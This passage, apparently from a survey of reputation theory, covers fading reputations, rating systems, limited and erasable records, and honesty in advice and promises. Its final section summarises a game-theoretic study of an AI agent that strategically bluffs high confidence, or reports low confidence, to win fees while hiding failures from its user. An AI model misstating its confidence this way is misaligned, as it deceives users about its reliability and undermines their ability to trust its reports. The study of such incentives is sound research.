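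This is consistent with the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on what clients believe at the date from which one starts counting. With p = 0.8, q = 0.6 and δ = 0.999, the guarantee exceeds 1 as long as clients believe there is at least about a 1 in 390,000 chance that the company is committed. Their belief starts far above that, at 1 in 100, but eventually drops below it. A lucky series of good ratings can lift it back above that level, though this becomes less likely as the record grows. Raising δ to 0.9999 lowers the critical belief to about 10⁻⁵⁶, so the guarantee stays above 1 for far longer, though not forever.

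The fading hardly affects the company's value on its first day. When δ is 0.999, earnings after the 5,000th period make up only 0.7 per cent of that value. With p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, threats can't sustain honesty. For these ratings, Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which a patient company's earnings, valued at the outset, are at least 1.75, even though it almost certainly ends up shading every report to clients who never rely on them.

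Later clients bear the loss, so clients may care a good deal about their place in the queue, as Cripps and colleagues observe. The theorem doesn't give a date by which the belief must have faded, so a client who knows only that a company is old can't tell how much of its original reputation is left. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* extends the result to clients who stay in the market and keep their impressions to themselves. Rating systems that hide part of the record can prevent the fading, because clients then never see enough to finish learning about the company.

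### Companies that change

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something to keep renewing clients' uncertainty. The obvious candidate is the possibility that the company changes. For example, after a bad meal at a good restaurant, people often suspect that the chef has left.

Mailath and Samuelson explored this in 2001 in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, where the company wants to avoid looking like a bad type. In the survey's version, the company is either normal or "inept", and an inept company always makes low effort, the equivalent of shading. Clients pay a price equal to the quality they expect and respond only to their current belief about the company's type. This rules out coordinated boycotts, which would be hard to organise if each client knew only their own experience.

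Suppose first that the company never changes. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a bad rating takes clients who are 99 per cent sure that the company is normal down to 95 per cent, which hurts the company. It takes clients who are 99.99 per cent sure down only to 99.95 per cent, so the company then has no reason to make an effort. This undermines effort at lower beliefs too. If clients expect low effort from both types, they learn nothing from ratings, so their belief doesn't change and they pay the lowest price. A company won't work hard to reach that point. When p = 1 − q, the only equilibrium in pure strategies is low effort throughout.

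Now suppose that in each period there is a 1 per cent chance that a new company secretly takes over, and that half of the newcomers are inept. Clients can then never be more than 98.9 per cent sure that the company is normal, and a bad rating at that point lowers their confidence to 94 per cent. This constant doubt benefits the company because it means that ratings always matter, so if effort costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which a normal company always makes the effort.

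Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, apply the idea to the committed type. With probability r per period, a new company takes over unseen, and with probability μ the newcomer is committed to honesty. However bad the record, there is then always a chance of at least rμ that a committed company has just arrived. The guarantee can therefore restart after any history, with rμ in place of the original prior. For the reporting game, their bound on the company's payoff from that point on works out as

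2 − 2[(1 − δ)(−ln(rμ)) − ln(1 − r)]/D,

where D is the smallest prediction error in a distrustful period, or 0.116 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.5.

With μ at 1 per cent and δ at 0.999, this gives a guarantee of 1.78 if replacement happens once in a thousand periods, and 1.72 if it happens once in a hundred thousand. When replacement is rare, its rate hardly matters because it enters through a logarithm. Frequent replacement does more harm, since a good record is then weak evidence about whoever runs the company now. If replacement happens once in twenty periods, the term −ln(1 − r) alone lowers the guarantee by 0.88.

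A lasting reputation of this kind doesn't ensure lasting honesty. Mailath and Samuelson adapt a model from Phelan's *Public trust and government betrayal* (2006), in which clients see conduct perfectly but again can't see replacements. Suppose r is 1 per cent and one newcomer in ten is committed. After a lie, clients put the chance that the company is committed at 0.1 per cent. Each truthful report roughly doubles that chance, and after nine in a row it reaches 94 per cent, when a normal company lies for certain. Before then, a normal company tells the truth at most half the time at each step, so the chance often falls back to 0.1 per cent. Clients still rely on the company except just after a lie, and a patient company earns close to 2.

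### Whether firms change in the right way

Mailath and Samuelson suggest that replacement can occur without a new owner, through the loss of a key employee, a disruption in essential supplies or a change in technology, but they don't estimate how often such things happen. The required rate of once in a thousand periods is plausible. For a company that reports every week, that is once in 19 years, and few companies keep the same character for longer.

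It is harder to assume that a change at the company is secret, because clients usually hear about a sale or a new chief executive. If they know the date, they can reconsider the company then and resume learning about its new management afterwards. The belief then fades between known changes. A hidden change is more likely to be internal, such as a new head of testing or a new bonus scheme.

The newcomers must also include some who are committed to honesty. This condition may fail when a company is sold, because a good name is worth most to a buyer who plans to exploit it. But the logarithm again keeps the guarantee from falling much when committed newcomers are rare. If only one newcomer in a million is committed, the guarantee at r = 0.001 and δ = 0.999 falls from 1.78 to 1.63. It disappears only if clients are sure that no committed newcomer will ever arrive.

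The most serious difficulty is that the manager who decides whether to shade a report may not expect to stay long. Suppose managers last five years on average, clients don't notice when one replaces another, and each manager cares only about their own tenure. With weekly reports, all rated, r is 1/260 and δ can't exceed 259/260. The guarantee is then 1.26, compared with 1.78 for a company that plans a thousand periods ahead. If the rater covers only one report in ten, or the reports are monthly, the formula guarantees nothing.

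## Can a coarse or short record outlast a full one?

If clients can read a company's whole record of noisy ratings, they eventually work out that it is the normal type, and its reputation fades. Showing them less can prevent this. In Ekmekci's rating systems, an operator shows clients only the company's current grade, from a finite set of grades. In other models, clients see the company's conduct perfectly, but only for the last few periods. In both cases, clients see too little to work out the company's type, so its reputation can last as long as the company does, though the company will not necessarily be honest.

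### A single announced grade

Ekmekci shows that when everyone knows the company is normal, hiding information can't raise the payoffs that players can attain. The algebra behind the ceiling of 1.75 explains why, at least when the company's conduct depends only on the grade its clients also see. Even at the grade where the company's prospects are best, it stays truthful only if a bad rating would worsen them, and it has no better grade to move to that would make up for bad luck. The ceiling is therefore the same however the operator defines the grades.

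The result changes if the company might be committed to honesty. Ekmekci proves that some finite rating system then has an equilibrium in which the company expects nearly its commitment payoff after every history. Unlike a guarantee that covers only the payoff expected at the start, this one still holds after a thousand periods or a long run of bad luck.

A small version for the reporting game shows how this can work. It is simpler than a general proof would require, and assumes a very patient company and a 20 per cent chance that the company is committed. As before, p is 0.9 and q is 0.5. The operator keeps a score from 0 to 100 and announces it each period. Clients see today's score but not past scores, past ratings or the company's age. A committed company is always truthful, and a normal one behaves as follows.

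| Score | Clients | Normal company | Its payoff today | How the score changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Rely | Shades | 3 | Stays after a good rating, falls 8 after a bad one |
| 9 to 99 | Rely | Tells the truth | 2 | Rises 1 after a good rating, falls 9 after a bad one |
| 0 to 8 | Don't rely | Shades | 1 | Rises 4 after any rating |

Each point of the score is worth a quarter of a unit of payoff. When its score is between 9 and 99, a truthful company gains one point with probability 0.9 and loses nine with probability 0.1, so its score stays the same on average. A company that shades loses four points on average, which are worth one unit, exactly what it gains by shading. Honesty is therefore just worthwhile at every score in this range, and a slightly larger penalty would make it strictly better.

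At 100, the company shades and earns 3, and its expected loss of four points brings the total back to 2. Telling the truth there would give it 2 less an expected loss of 0.8 points, or 1.8 altogether. At scores from 0 to 8, it earns 1 by shading and gains four points, which again makes 2. So whatever its score, today's payoff plus the expected change in the account comes to 2. The account can never hold more than 25 units, so over a long enough life the company must average 2. Even at a score of 0, it is only about 25 units behind a company at 100, which matters little to a very patient company. (If δ is below 1, the steps need small adjustments, because points earned today pay off later.)

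Clients' behaviour also has to make sense. At scores from 9 to 99, both types of company tell the truth, so clients are right to rely on them. At 100, a normal company certainly shades, so clients should rely only if the company is at least as likely to be committed as normal. Both types reach 100 equally often, but a normal company stays there for two periods on average and a committed one for ten, because shading brings bad ratings five times as often. A normal company therefore spends about 1.2 per cent of its life at 100, and a committed one about 5.8 per cent. Normal companies start out four times as common, but about 54 per cent of companies at 100 are committed, so clients rely. At scores from 0 to 8, four companies in five are normal, and clients are right to stay away.

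A client who could see the full record of a company that scores 100 would notice that its ratings had always got worse after it reached the top, and would conclude that the company was normal. Clients who see only the announced score can't detect this pattern, even if they arrive after ten thousand periods, so at a score of 100 they always think the chance that the company is committed is about 54 per cent.

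The top grade is also where the committed type has its effect. Without that type, nobody would rely on a company that scored 100, so the company would have no reward there to offset bad luck at lower grades. Including it makes a normal company in this example truthful in about 97.5 per cent of periods, compared with 75 per cent at the old ceiling. The same method works for p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, where threats alone can't support any honesty. But shading then brings bad ratings only twice as often as truthfulness does, so clients must initially believe there is more than a one-in-three chance that the company is committed. Ekmekci's theorem doesn't depend on this simple scheme, and a more elaborate system could separate the types more sharply at the top.

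The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists under a well-chosen system. It doesn't rule out worse equilibria under the same system or explain how clients and the company would come to agree on the good one. In the small version, the operator must also know p, q and what the company gains by shading. If shading gained the company 1.2 instead of 1, the penalty of nine points would be too small and the company would shade at every score. An operator who set the penalty higher to be safe would punish honest companies more for bad luck.

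The operator also has to decide whether the system should favour buyers or sellers, since the same signals can support either. Ekmekci constructs other finite rating systems that raise the payoffs of almost all buyers while lowering the seller's. A marketplace funded by sellers' fees has a reason to choose a system that sellers prefer.

### Clients who see only recent reports

Clients may also see little because records are short. Suppose there is no noise, but each client sees only whether the company's last report was truthful. If clients think it likely enough that the company is committed, the reporting game has an equilibrium in which clients rely after a truthful report and a normal company shades. After a shaded report, clients know that the company is normal. In this equilibrium, it then tells the truth half the time, and clients rely with probability (2δ − 1)/(2δ), or about 0.495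 at δ = 0.99.

The company's value is 2 after a truthful report and 3 − 1/δ (1.99 at δ = 0.99) after a shaded one, so it earns nearly its commitment payoff after every history. But it spends a third of its time in the state where it exploits clients and two-thirds in the state where it is honest half the time, so only one report in three is truthful. Clients who deal with a normal company get 1 on average, the same as if they never relied on it and it shaded every report.

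Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study this cycle of building and exploiting a reputation when clients see only the last K periods of conduct. Once the company has been honest for K periods in a row, it tells one profitable lie. It then has to rebuild its reputation, and it mixes honesty with further lies until it has again been honest for K periods in a row.

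They find that trust returns gradually, even though clients can see the lapse and know exactly what type of company they face. In the reporting game, this happens if the temptation to lie grows with trust. Suppose that shading gains the company 1 when clients don't rely on the report and 2 when they do, so that its payoff from a report that clients wrongly trust is 4. Suppose also that clients see the last three reports in order and that the company is very patient. Clients then rely on the report with probability 0.35 right after a lapse, 0.8 after one truthful report, 0.95 after two and 1 after three. Because the company is more tempted to shade as trust rises, clients must keep raising the reward for another truthful report.

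During the rebuilding, the company is truthful half the time, which is just enough for clients to rely on it. A client who sees a lapse followed by two truthful reports knows that the company is normal and intends to cheat once its record is clean. The client can rely on it anyway, because the victim will probably be a later client who can no longer see the lapse. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble, which informed clients benefit from and help inflate at the expense of later, uninformed ones.

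Uninformed clients still have a good reason to trust a clean record. A normal company that is truthful half the time takes an average of 14 periods to produce three truthful reports in a row, and then shades the next one. It therefore has a clean record in only one period in 15, while an established committed company always has one. A client who arrives long after the company started should rely on a clean record if the initial chance of a committed company was at least 1 in 16. If clients see the last six reports instead, a normal company has a clean record in only one period in 127, and an initial chance of 1 in 128 is enough. The minimum record length therefore depends on how suspicious clients are. Liu and Skrzypacz's result also requires a minimum length. Above that minimum, a patient company's payoff approaches the commitment payoff after every history.

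Longer records also make the company somewhat more honest, but only up to a point. In these cycles, a normal company tells the truth in 33 per cent of periods when clients see one report and 47 per cent when they see three. With six reports the figure is just under 50 per cent, so a company can have a lasting reputation of this kind and still lie about half the time.

The cycle depends on the possibility that the company is the committed type. If everyone knew that the company was normal, nobody would rely on a spotless record just before the planned lie, and the company would have no reason to build one. This fits the finding in Liu and Skrzypacz's earlier working paper, *Limited Records and Reputation*, that equilibria with limited records differ sharply depending on whether clients are certain of the company's type.

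### Clients who see only a count

In Pei's *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, clients know even less, because they see only how many of the company's last K actions were of each kind, not their order. A patient enough company still gets approximately its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even when the chance that it is committed is small.

The explanation depends on whether a company that has spoiled a clean record will ever want to restore it. Suppose shading gains the company slightly less when clients rely on its report than when they don't, say 0.9 instead of 1, perhaps because clients who rely on a false report are more likely to complain. Now suppose the company shades once from a clean record, then tells the truth until the lapse is about to drop out of view. One more truthful report will give it a clean record, while shading again will leave it with one fresh lapse,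 just as the first lie did.

The company therefore faces the same choice about the future as when its record was clean and it chose to lie. Its gain from lying is now higher, because clients trust a record with a lapse less than a clean one. (If they didn't, the company would have no reason to restore its clean record.) So it lies again. Once a normal company with a clean record lies, it never regains a clean record, so it can lie from one only once.

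This makes a clean record very reassuring. If δ is 0.999 and represents the chance of staying in business, a committed company lasts 1,000 periods on average, nearly all of them with a clean record. Even if there are 99 normal companies for each committed one, those 99 can shade from a clean record at most 99 times between them. As long as clients don't know how old a company is, the chance that its next report after a clean record is false is at most about 9 per cent. Clients therefore rely on clean records, and a company can always earn 2 by keeping its record clean. If K is 10, the wait for the first full record lowers this by at most about 0.02.

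If shading gains the company 1 whether or not clients rely on its reports, a company with a clean record can be exactly indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the cycle with one truthful report in three is possible. If the gain is even slightly smaller when clients rely on the reports, that cycle breaks down. The gain is likely to be larger when they do if a false report earns the company more money the more people believe it.

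Pei's result is less reassuring for clients. Their best outcome is a truthful report that they rely on every time, and they come close to it in all equilibria only if K is below a cutoff. A longer memory (a larger K) keeps each lie in view of more clients, who can all punish it, but it also gives each client less reason to do so.

Suppose a company shades one report in every K, so that exactly one lapse is always in view. Clients can't tell when the lapse happened, so they expect the next report to be truthful with probability (K − 1)/K. If K is 1, the company always shades, and clients who see a lapse are right not to rely on its next report. If K is 2, it is truthful half the time, and clients are indifferent between relying on the report and not. If K is 10, it is truthful 90 per cent of the time, and clients who see the lapse do better by relying on the next report than by punishing the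 company.

If K is 10 and clients always rely on the reports, the company earns 2.1 instead of 2 when each lie gains it 1, and 2.09 when each lie gains it 0.9. Clients can't prevent this by threatening punishment, because none of them would want to carry it out. More generally, if clients rely on reports that are truthful with probability at least x, a single lapse stops them from relying only when (K − 1)/K is below x, or K is below 1/(1 − x). In the reporting game, x is 1/2, so only K = 1 works. If clients required a 95 per cent chance of the truth, any K below 20 would work. How much of the record to show them therefore depends on how much a false report would harm them.

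### Records that the company can edit

In the models above, the operator or the clients' short memory determines what disappears from view. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) lets the company decide. At the end of each period, the company can pay a cost c to erase that period's action from its record. It can't alter or invent entries, or erase older ones. Clients see the remaining actions in order, but not how many are missing or how old the company is. Pei has in mind sellers who bribe unhappy buyers to delete their reviews or threaten to sue them for defamation.

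Pei assumes that erasing an action costs less than being honest, which in the reporting game means that c is below 1. The honest type always tells the truth and never erases anything. The other type, which Pei calls opportunistic, is a normal company that can also erase its actions, and it decides whether to tell the truth and whether to erase based on profit.

If clients know that the company is opportunistic, it shades every report in every equilibrium. With its best possible record, the company could always shade a report, erase the evidence and keep that record for less than the cost of honesty. Clients expect this and don't rely on the company when it has that record, so it has no reason to build one.

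A chance that the company is honest restores the motive to build a reputation. An opportunistic company can't pass as honest just by having no bad entries, because everyone knows that it could have erased them, but it can produce a longer list of good ones. In every equilibrium, clients trust the company more as its good record grows, while an opportunistic company becomes less likely to tell the truth and more likely to erase its lies. Once the record is long enough, clients are certain that the company is honest. An opportunistic company with such a record can shade and erase in every period, earning 2.9 each time when c is 0.1.

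Yet this prize is worth almost nothing to a new company. Pei treats δ as the product of the company's patience and its chance of surviving each period. For any level of patience and any probability that the company is honest, if its expected life is long enough, its payoff in every equilibrium is at most (1 − δ)c/δ above what it could get without any trust. In the reporting game, with δ at 0.99 and c at 0.1, its payoff is at most 1.001.

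The reason is that an opportunistic company will build its record for only a limited time. Each truthful report must raise the company's future value by at least (1 − δ)(1 − c)/δ, about 0.009 with these numbers, or the company would shade and erase instead. That value starts at no less than 1 and can't exceed 3, so the company will build for at most 220 periods.

Clients learn too slowly for that. Suppose companies live for a million periods on average, so that δ is 0.99 almost entirely because of impatience. An honest company then has a record shorter than 220 reports in only about one period in 4,500. An opportunistic company that keeps shading and erasing could have a short record for its whole life. If all opportunistic companies did this, clients would think a company with a short record was almost certainly opportunistic, even if 99 companies in 100 were honest.

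For clients to trust a growing record soon enough, some opportunistic companies must therefore give up by telling a lie and leaving it on the record, after which clients never rely on them again. A company will accept this only if carrying on is worth hardly more to it than permanent distrust, which is why its payoff from the start must be so low. An honest company with the same payoffs does no better, since an opportunistic one could always copy it.

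The loss falls mainly on new companies. Clients as a group lose little when opportunistic companies are rare, because nearly all clients deal with honest companies that passed the 220th report long ago. But an impatient owner has to wait through the periods before that report for the reward, and with δ at 0.99 those periods carry about 89 per cent of the weight in the owner's payoff.

Showing less of the record doesn't solve the problem here. In Pei's model, the honest company can commit to a disclosure rule, such as revealing only half of its good reports, so that a short record looks less suspicious. If companies live long enough, no such rule gives an opportunistic company a higher payoff than it would get if clients saw no records. In the reporting game, that no-record payoff is close to 1 whenever the chance that a company is honest is below one-half.

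The company in Pei's model can only delete entries from its record. If it could easily turn a bad entry into a good one, it would never tell the truth, because lying and then rewriting the record would always earn it more. Hiding the past can therefore help sustain a reputation when an operator does it by a fixed rule, but not when the company can easily do it itself.

### How far the results carry over

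The models differ in what they let clients see and in how much they prove.

| Model | What each client sees | Noise | Result for a patient company | Equilibria covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekmekci | The current grade | Yes | Nearly the commitment payoff after every history | At least one, under a suitable system |
| Liu and Skrzypacz | The last K actions, in order | No | Cycles of building and spending a reputation | Those in which the company either copies the committed type or is fully opportunistic |
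| Pei on short memories | Counts of the last K actions | No | Nearly the commitment payoff; clients near their best outcome only if K is below a cutoff | All |
| Pei on erasable records | Every action not erased, in order | No, but the company can erase | Almost no gain from reputation if its expected life is long enough | All |

The results that hold for all equilibria assume that clients see the recorded conduct without error, while the result for noisy signals is only that a good equilibrium exists. None of these results fully covers most real rating systems, where signals are noisy and people may not settle on the good equilibrium.

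Pei's argument about clean records, for example, relies on an honest company always having one. If an honest company gets a good rating with probability p = 0.9, it gets ten in a row only 35 per cent of the time. A client who sees one bad rating in the last ten can't conclude that the company is normal, and a company that lies after a clean run can get its clean record back by luck.

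## How does a reputation for truthfulness differ from one for good conduct?

In the reporting game, telling the truth is one of the company's two actions, and the same results would hold if the actions were hard work and idleness. Real honesty depends on how words relate to facts or deeds. If two builders use the same cheap materials to build identical walls, the one who promised cheap materials is honest and the one who promised good materials isn't. To judge honesty, a rater must know what the party said. For a factual claim, the rater must also know what was true, and for a promise, what the party then did and whether it could have done otherwise. Raters usually lack some of this information. For example, scores miss lies when nobody has compared the words with the facts.

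### Advisers who may be wrong

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting that credibility.

Suppose an adviser earns a fee of 1 for each consultation and has a discount factor δ of 0.9. A lie brings an extra gain, but clients discover it at once and never return. Future fees are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so a lie that gains less than 9 leaves the adviser worse off. An adviser with no scruples may therefore be accurate for years on small matters, then lie the first time the gain exceeds 9. A client with a large decision to make can't rely much on a record built from small ones.

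The lie in this example is obvious afterwards because the adviser knew the truth. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is noisy, such as company insiders and market gurus. An honest adviser is sometimes wrong, so an opportunist can pass off lies as mistakes and manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

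For example, suppose an honest guru's information is right 80 per cent of the time. An opportunist with equally good information reverses one forecast in five, and so is right 68 per cent of the time. If clients know these figures, each wrong forecast multiplies the odds that the guru is honest by 0.2/0.32, or 0.625, and three right ones are enough to restore them. The odds that an opportunist is honest take about 115 forecasts, on average, to fall a hundredfold. If the information were right 95 per cent of the time, they would take only about 24. Advisers in subjects where honest experts are often wrong can therefore lie for much longer before clients detect it.

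More careful rating wouldn't remove this noise, because the rater in the example already knows which forecasts were wrong. The rater would have to know what the guru believed at the time to distinguish lies from mistakes.

Concern for reputation can make even a well-meaning adviser withhold the truth. *Dynamic Persuasion* describes research in which a sender's wish to appear competent or unbiased distorts communication. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studied an adviser who shares the client's goals but fears looking biased.

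Suppose a client thinks it equally likely that an adviser is well-meaning or is a disguised salesman who always says "buy". A well-meaning adviser's opinion of a product is right 80 per cent of the time, and the client expects such an adviser to state it frankly. If the adviser says "buy" and the product turns out well, the client's belief that the adviser is well-meaning falls from 50 to 44 per cent, because a salesman would have said the same. If the product turns out badly, that belief falls to 17 per cent. But if the adviser says "don't buy", the client is sure that the adviser is well-meaning, even if the advice proves wrong.

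A well-meaning adviser who expects to be more useful later, once trusted, is therefore tempted to warn clients against products that seem good. Clients who understand this temptation learn less from a warning. In Morris's model, if the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. A rater who compared this adviser's statements with the adviser's real opinions would conclude that the adviser lies, despite having good motives.

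### Keeping one's word

Promises avoid some of these difficulties, because it's often easier to check whether a party did what it announced than whether it described the world truthfully. Firms promise bonuses to employees and quality to customers, and AI developers make promises about safety. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) examines when a record of kept promises earns a patient firm its commitment payoff.

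In their main example, a firm's production cost is equally likely to be low or high each period, and only the firm sees which. The firm announces whether it will supply high or low quality, a customer decides whether to trust it, and the firm then acts. The customer sees the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period, but not what it promised or supplied in those periods.

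A trusted firm that supplies high quality earns 1 when its cost is low and loses 1 when its cost is high. If it supplies low quality, it earns 2 at either cost. Without trust, a firm earns 0 from low quality and loses money on high quality. The customer gains 2 from trusting a firm that supplies high quality and loses 3 from trusting one that doesn't, so the customer will trust a firm only if the chance of high quality is at least 60 per cent.

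If the firm had a reputation for always supplying high quality, it would earn 1 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 0. With a reputation for keeping its word, it could promise high quality only when its cost was low and announce low quality otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Honesty has the advantage over good conduct here because an honest firm can adapt to its circumstances, as long as it announces its quality beforehand.

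The firm may be an honest type or an opportunistic one. Unlike the commitment type in the reporting game, the honest type chooses its announcements strategically, but it must then do what it announced if it can. An opportunistic firm can announce anything and then do whatever is most profitable.

If the firm can always supply either quality, there are equilibria in which both types earn 0, so a patient opportunistic firm cannot be sure of earning nearly 0.5 by keeping its promises until customers trust it. The working paper *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) contrasts this result with the case where customers are slightly unsure which actions are possible.

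It's easy to construct such an equilibrium. Suppose both types always announce low quality and supply it. Both have perfect records, so customers learn nothing about which type they face. If a firm ever did promise high quality, customers would assume, despite its perfect record, that it was opportunistic and about to break its word. An honest firm therefore has no reason to make that promise, since it would have to supply high quality to customers who didn't trust it. An opportunistic firm could make the promise and keep it at a loss, but this would add only one more kept promise to its record, just as promising and supplying low quality would.

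Now suppose circumstances sometimes take away the firm's choice. A contractor who is ill can't do high-quality work, and a firm facing an inspection may be unable to risk low quality. An honest firm that knows it can supply only high quality has to announce high quality, so customers can't assume that every such promise comes from an opportunist.

If customers still refuse to trust the firm, they must believe that firms break at least 40 per cent of these promises. Only opportunistic firms break promises they could keep, so customers think the firm more likely to be honest each time it keeps its word. The doubling argument from the reporting game then applies, so a patient firm of either type can get nearly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

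This argument assumes that the firm knows what it can do when it makes the promise. A firm that often misjudges this will break promises it meant to keep, as Lincoln Electric did in 1992. The company had promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses at newly acquired foreign operations wiped out the surplus and made it hard to pay high bonuses.

A firm's reputation for honesty may decline even if it never lies. An honest firm may choose promises that are unlikely to fail, while the most profitable promises are riskier. A firm that makes the profitable promises and keeps every one it can may then break its word more often than customers expect of an honest firm. The theorem therefore requires a high enough probability that the firm knows its options when it makes the announcement. As that probability approaches one, the share of periods in which customers distrust the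 firm, with later periods discounted, approaches zero.

Customers' uncertainty about what the firm can do therefore helps, while the firm's own uncertainty hurts. A rater might reduce the harm by recording whether the firm could still have kept a promise it broke, but customers in the model see only that the firm broke it.

A more detailed record wouldn't necessarily help either. Fudenberg and colleagues extend their theorem to customers who also see a limited number of past promises and actions, but give an example where the theorem fails if customers see all of them. An opportunistic firm then has to both make and keep the same promises as an honest one, and those promises may not be the most profitable.

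The result also depends on the firm announcing its intended action. If it announced only whether its cost was high or low, it could tell the truth without committing to any particular quality, so there would still be an equilibrium in which it always supplied low quality and nobody trusted it.

### Conduct whose circumstances are hidden

Sometimes the audience sees what a party did but not the circumstances that made it right or wrong. For example, people may know how often an adviser said "buy" without knowing which products were good. The standard guarantees are of little use here, but *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, final version 2025) shows when a reputation can still work.

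In one of their examples, a seafood restaurant's catch is equally likely to be good or bad each day, and only the chef knows which. Past customers' experience reveals how often the chef cooked carefully, but not what the fish was like. A customer who eats there gains 2 from good fish cooked with care and loses 1 from anything else. The chef would like a reputation for cooking carefully when the fish is good and saving the effort when it's bad. That reputation would be enough to attract customers.

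That chef cooks carefully on half of all nights, as do a chef who decides by tossing a coin and one who takes care only when the fish is bad. The table compares the three. The last two columns show each chef's average cost per night if careful cooking costs 1 on a good night and either 1.5 or 0.5 on a bad one.

| When the chef takes care | Customer's average payoff from eating there | Chef's cost if care is harder with bad fish (1.5) | Chef's cost if care is easier with bad fish (0.5) |
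|---|---|---|---|
| Good nights only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A random half of nights | −0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Bad nights only | −1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If cooking carefully is harder with bad fish, a chef who cooks carefully half the time will do so on nights when the fish is good. Customers can work this out, so the visible pattern is as informative to them as the catch itself. A patient chef then earns at least about 1.5, the full commitment payoff, in every equilibrium, however small the chance that the chef is committed to the right conduct.

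If care is easier with bad fish, a normal chef prefers to take care on nights when the fish is bad, which are the wrong nights. When customers think a committed chef is very unlikely, the chef's payoff is then close to 0, however patient the chef is. Customers have the same information in both cases, and only the chef's temptation differs.

The general condition is that the right strategy must be strictly more profitable for the party than any other strategy producing the same visible pattern, for every audience response that could make sense given that pattern. Luo and Wolitzky call such a strategy "confound-defeating". For the proof, suppose a normal chef were producing the right pattern in the wrong way. The chef could switch to the right nights, save money today and leave exactly the same record, so the original strategy can't have been part of an equilibrium.

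Careful cooking half the time wouldn't reassure customers if they thought the chef might be another committed type, one who always tossed a coin. The theorem therefore excludes such types, or requires customers to think them sufficiently unlikely compared with the right one.

The condition is especially demanding for advice, because a false recommendation is as easy to make as a true one. An adviser who recommends half of all products does just as well by recommending the bad half, so truthful advice is never strictly more profitable than false advice with the same frequency of "buy". Even a slight disadvantage to lying, perhaps from discomfort or legal risk, can break this tie. An adviser who says "buy" half the time then does best by saying it about the good half. If the adviser is patient enough, this disadvantage can support a reputation for truthful advice even when it is much too small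 to prevent any single lie and nobody ever checks whether the advice is accurate.

This result is encouraging for raters who can't observe the facts. But it requires them to know the direction of the adviser's private costs, and a commission on bad products could easily reverse that direction.

### A reputation for being fairly honest

If the audience does learn the facts afterwards, a party may prefer a reputation for partial honesty. One example in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) is a health agency that can warn the public about an infectious disease. The agency always wants the public to take precautions, but the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. After each period, everyone learns whether the warning was justified.

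Suppose the risk is high in 30 per cent of periods. If the agency is always truthful, people take precautions 30 per cent of the time. If it could commit to a rule, it would always warn when the risk was high and also give false warnings in three-sevenths of low-risk periods. Half of its warnings would then be true, which is just enough for people to heed them, and they would take precautions 60 per cent of the time. Only the agency would benefit, because people would make the right choice in 70 per cent of periods, the same as if they never took precautions.

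Now suppose the public thinks the agency might be a type committed to giving false warnings in 40 per cent of low-risk periods. A patient agency can imitate this type and, in every equilibrium, persuade people to take precautions about 58 per cent of the time. One false warning doesn't destroy its reputation, because the committed type gives them too.

Mathevet and colleagues use computations and proofs to describe how the agency behaves in its best equilibrium. With rare exceptions in their computations, the better its reputation, the more likely it is to lie. At a very high reputation, a normal agency lies in every low-risk period and people still follow its warnings. In the example, this happens only if people are at least 95 per cent sure that the agency is the committed type.

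At lower reputations, the agency sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, so it must be indifferent between the two. When everyone knows that a company is normal, as in the reporting game, so much trust is lost in keeping it indifferent that the company gains nothing by mixing lies and truth. For the agency, a change in reputation can reward the truth or penalise a lie without a breakdown of trust, so a patient agency avoids nearly all of that loss.

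For any fixed discount factor, an agency that imitates a type too close to the ideal rule earns no more than it could without any reputation, unless its reputation is extremely high. The example suggests why. If the committed type gave false warnings in 42.8 per cent of low-risk periods, just below the ideal rate, people would have to be 99.9 per cent sure they faced this type before a normal agency could lie freely. At a reputation of one-half, they would heed warnings only if the normal agency lied in at most 42.9 per cent of low-risk periods. Because the two types behave so similarly, a good record hardly improves the agency's reputation, so there is little reward for restraint.

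### An AI agent that reports its own confidence

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, apply these ideas to an AI agent that may misstate its confidence to win work. A user has a series of tasks. For each one, the agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports high or low confidence. The user either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself, which takes more effort but always succeeds. If she values success at 10 and her own effort at 4, and the fee is 1, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 70 per cent.

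The agent collects its fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is, so a failure after a confident report could mean that the agent bluffed or that it was honest but unlucky. When the user does a task herself, she learns nothing about the agent. An agent that expects to fail can therefore avoid a visible failure by reporting low confidence, so that she does the task instead.

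The theory covers two periods and excludes any equilibrium whose final-period play leaves both sides worse off than another equilibrium's would. Honest reporting by a strategic agent is never an equilibrium, because if the user expected honesty, she would attribute every failure to bad luck, and the agent could bluff without penalty.

Like the health agency, the agent bluffs more when its reputation is better. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it reports high confidence on every task. If it would lose her trust, it compares today's fee with the risk to tomorrow's. For example, if hard tasks fail 70 per cent of the time, the agent bluffs on all of them when it values today's fee at more than 0.7 times tomorrow's. Below that threshold, it bluffs at a rate that leaves the user undecided about forgiving a failure, and making the agent more patient changes how often she forgives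 but not how often it bluffs.

A strategic agent may also report low confidence on tasks it would probably complete, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. If the user thinks that at least half are honest, high confidence remains a better sign of success than low confidence because of the honest agents' reports.

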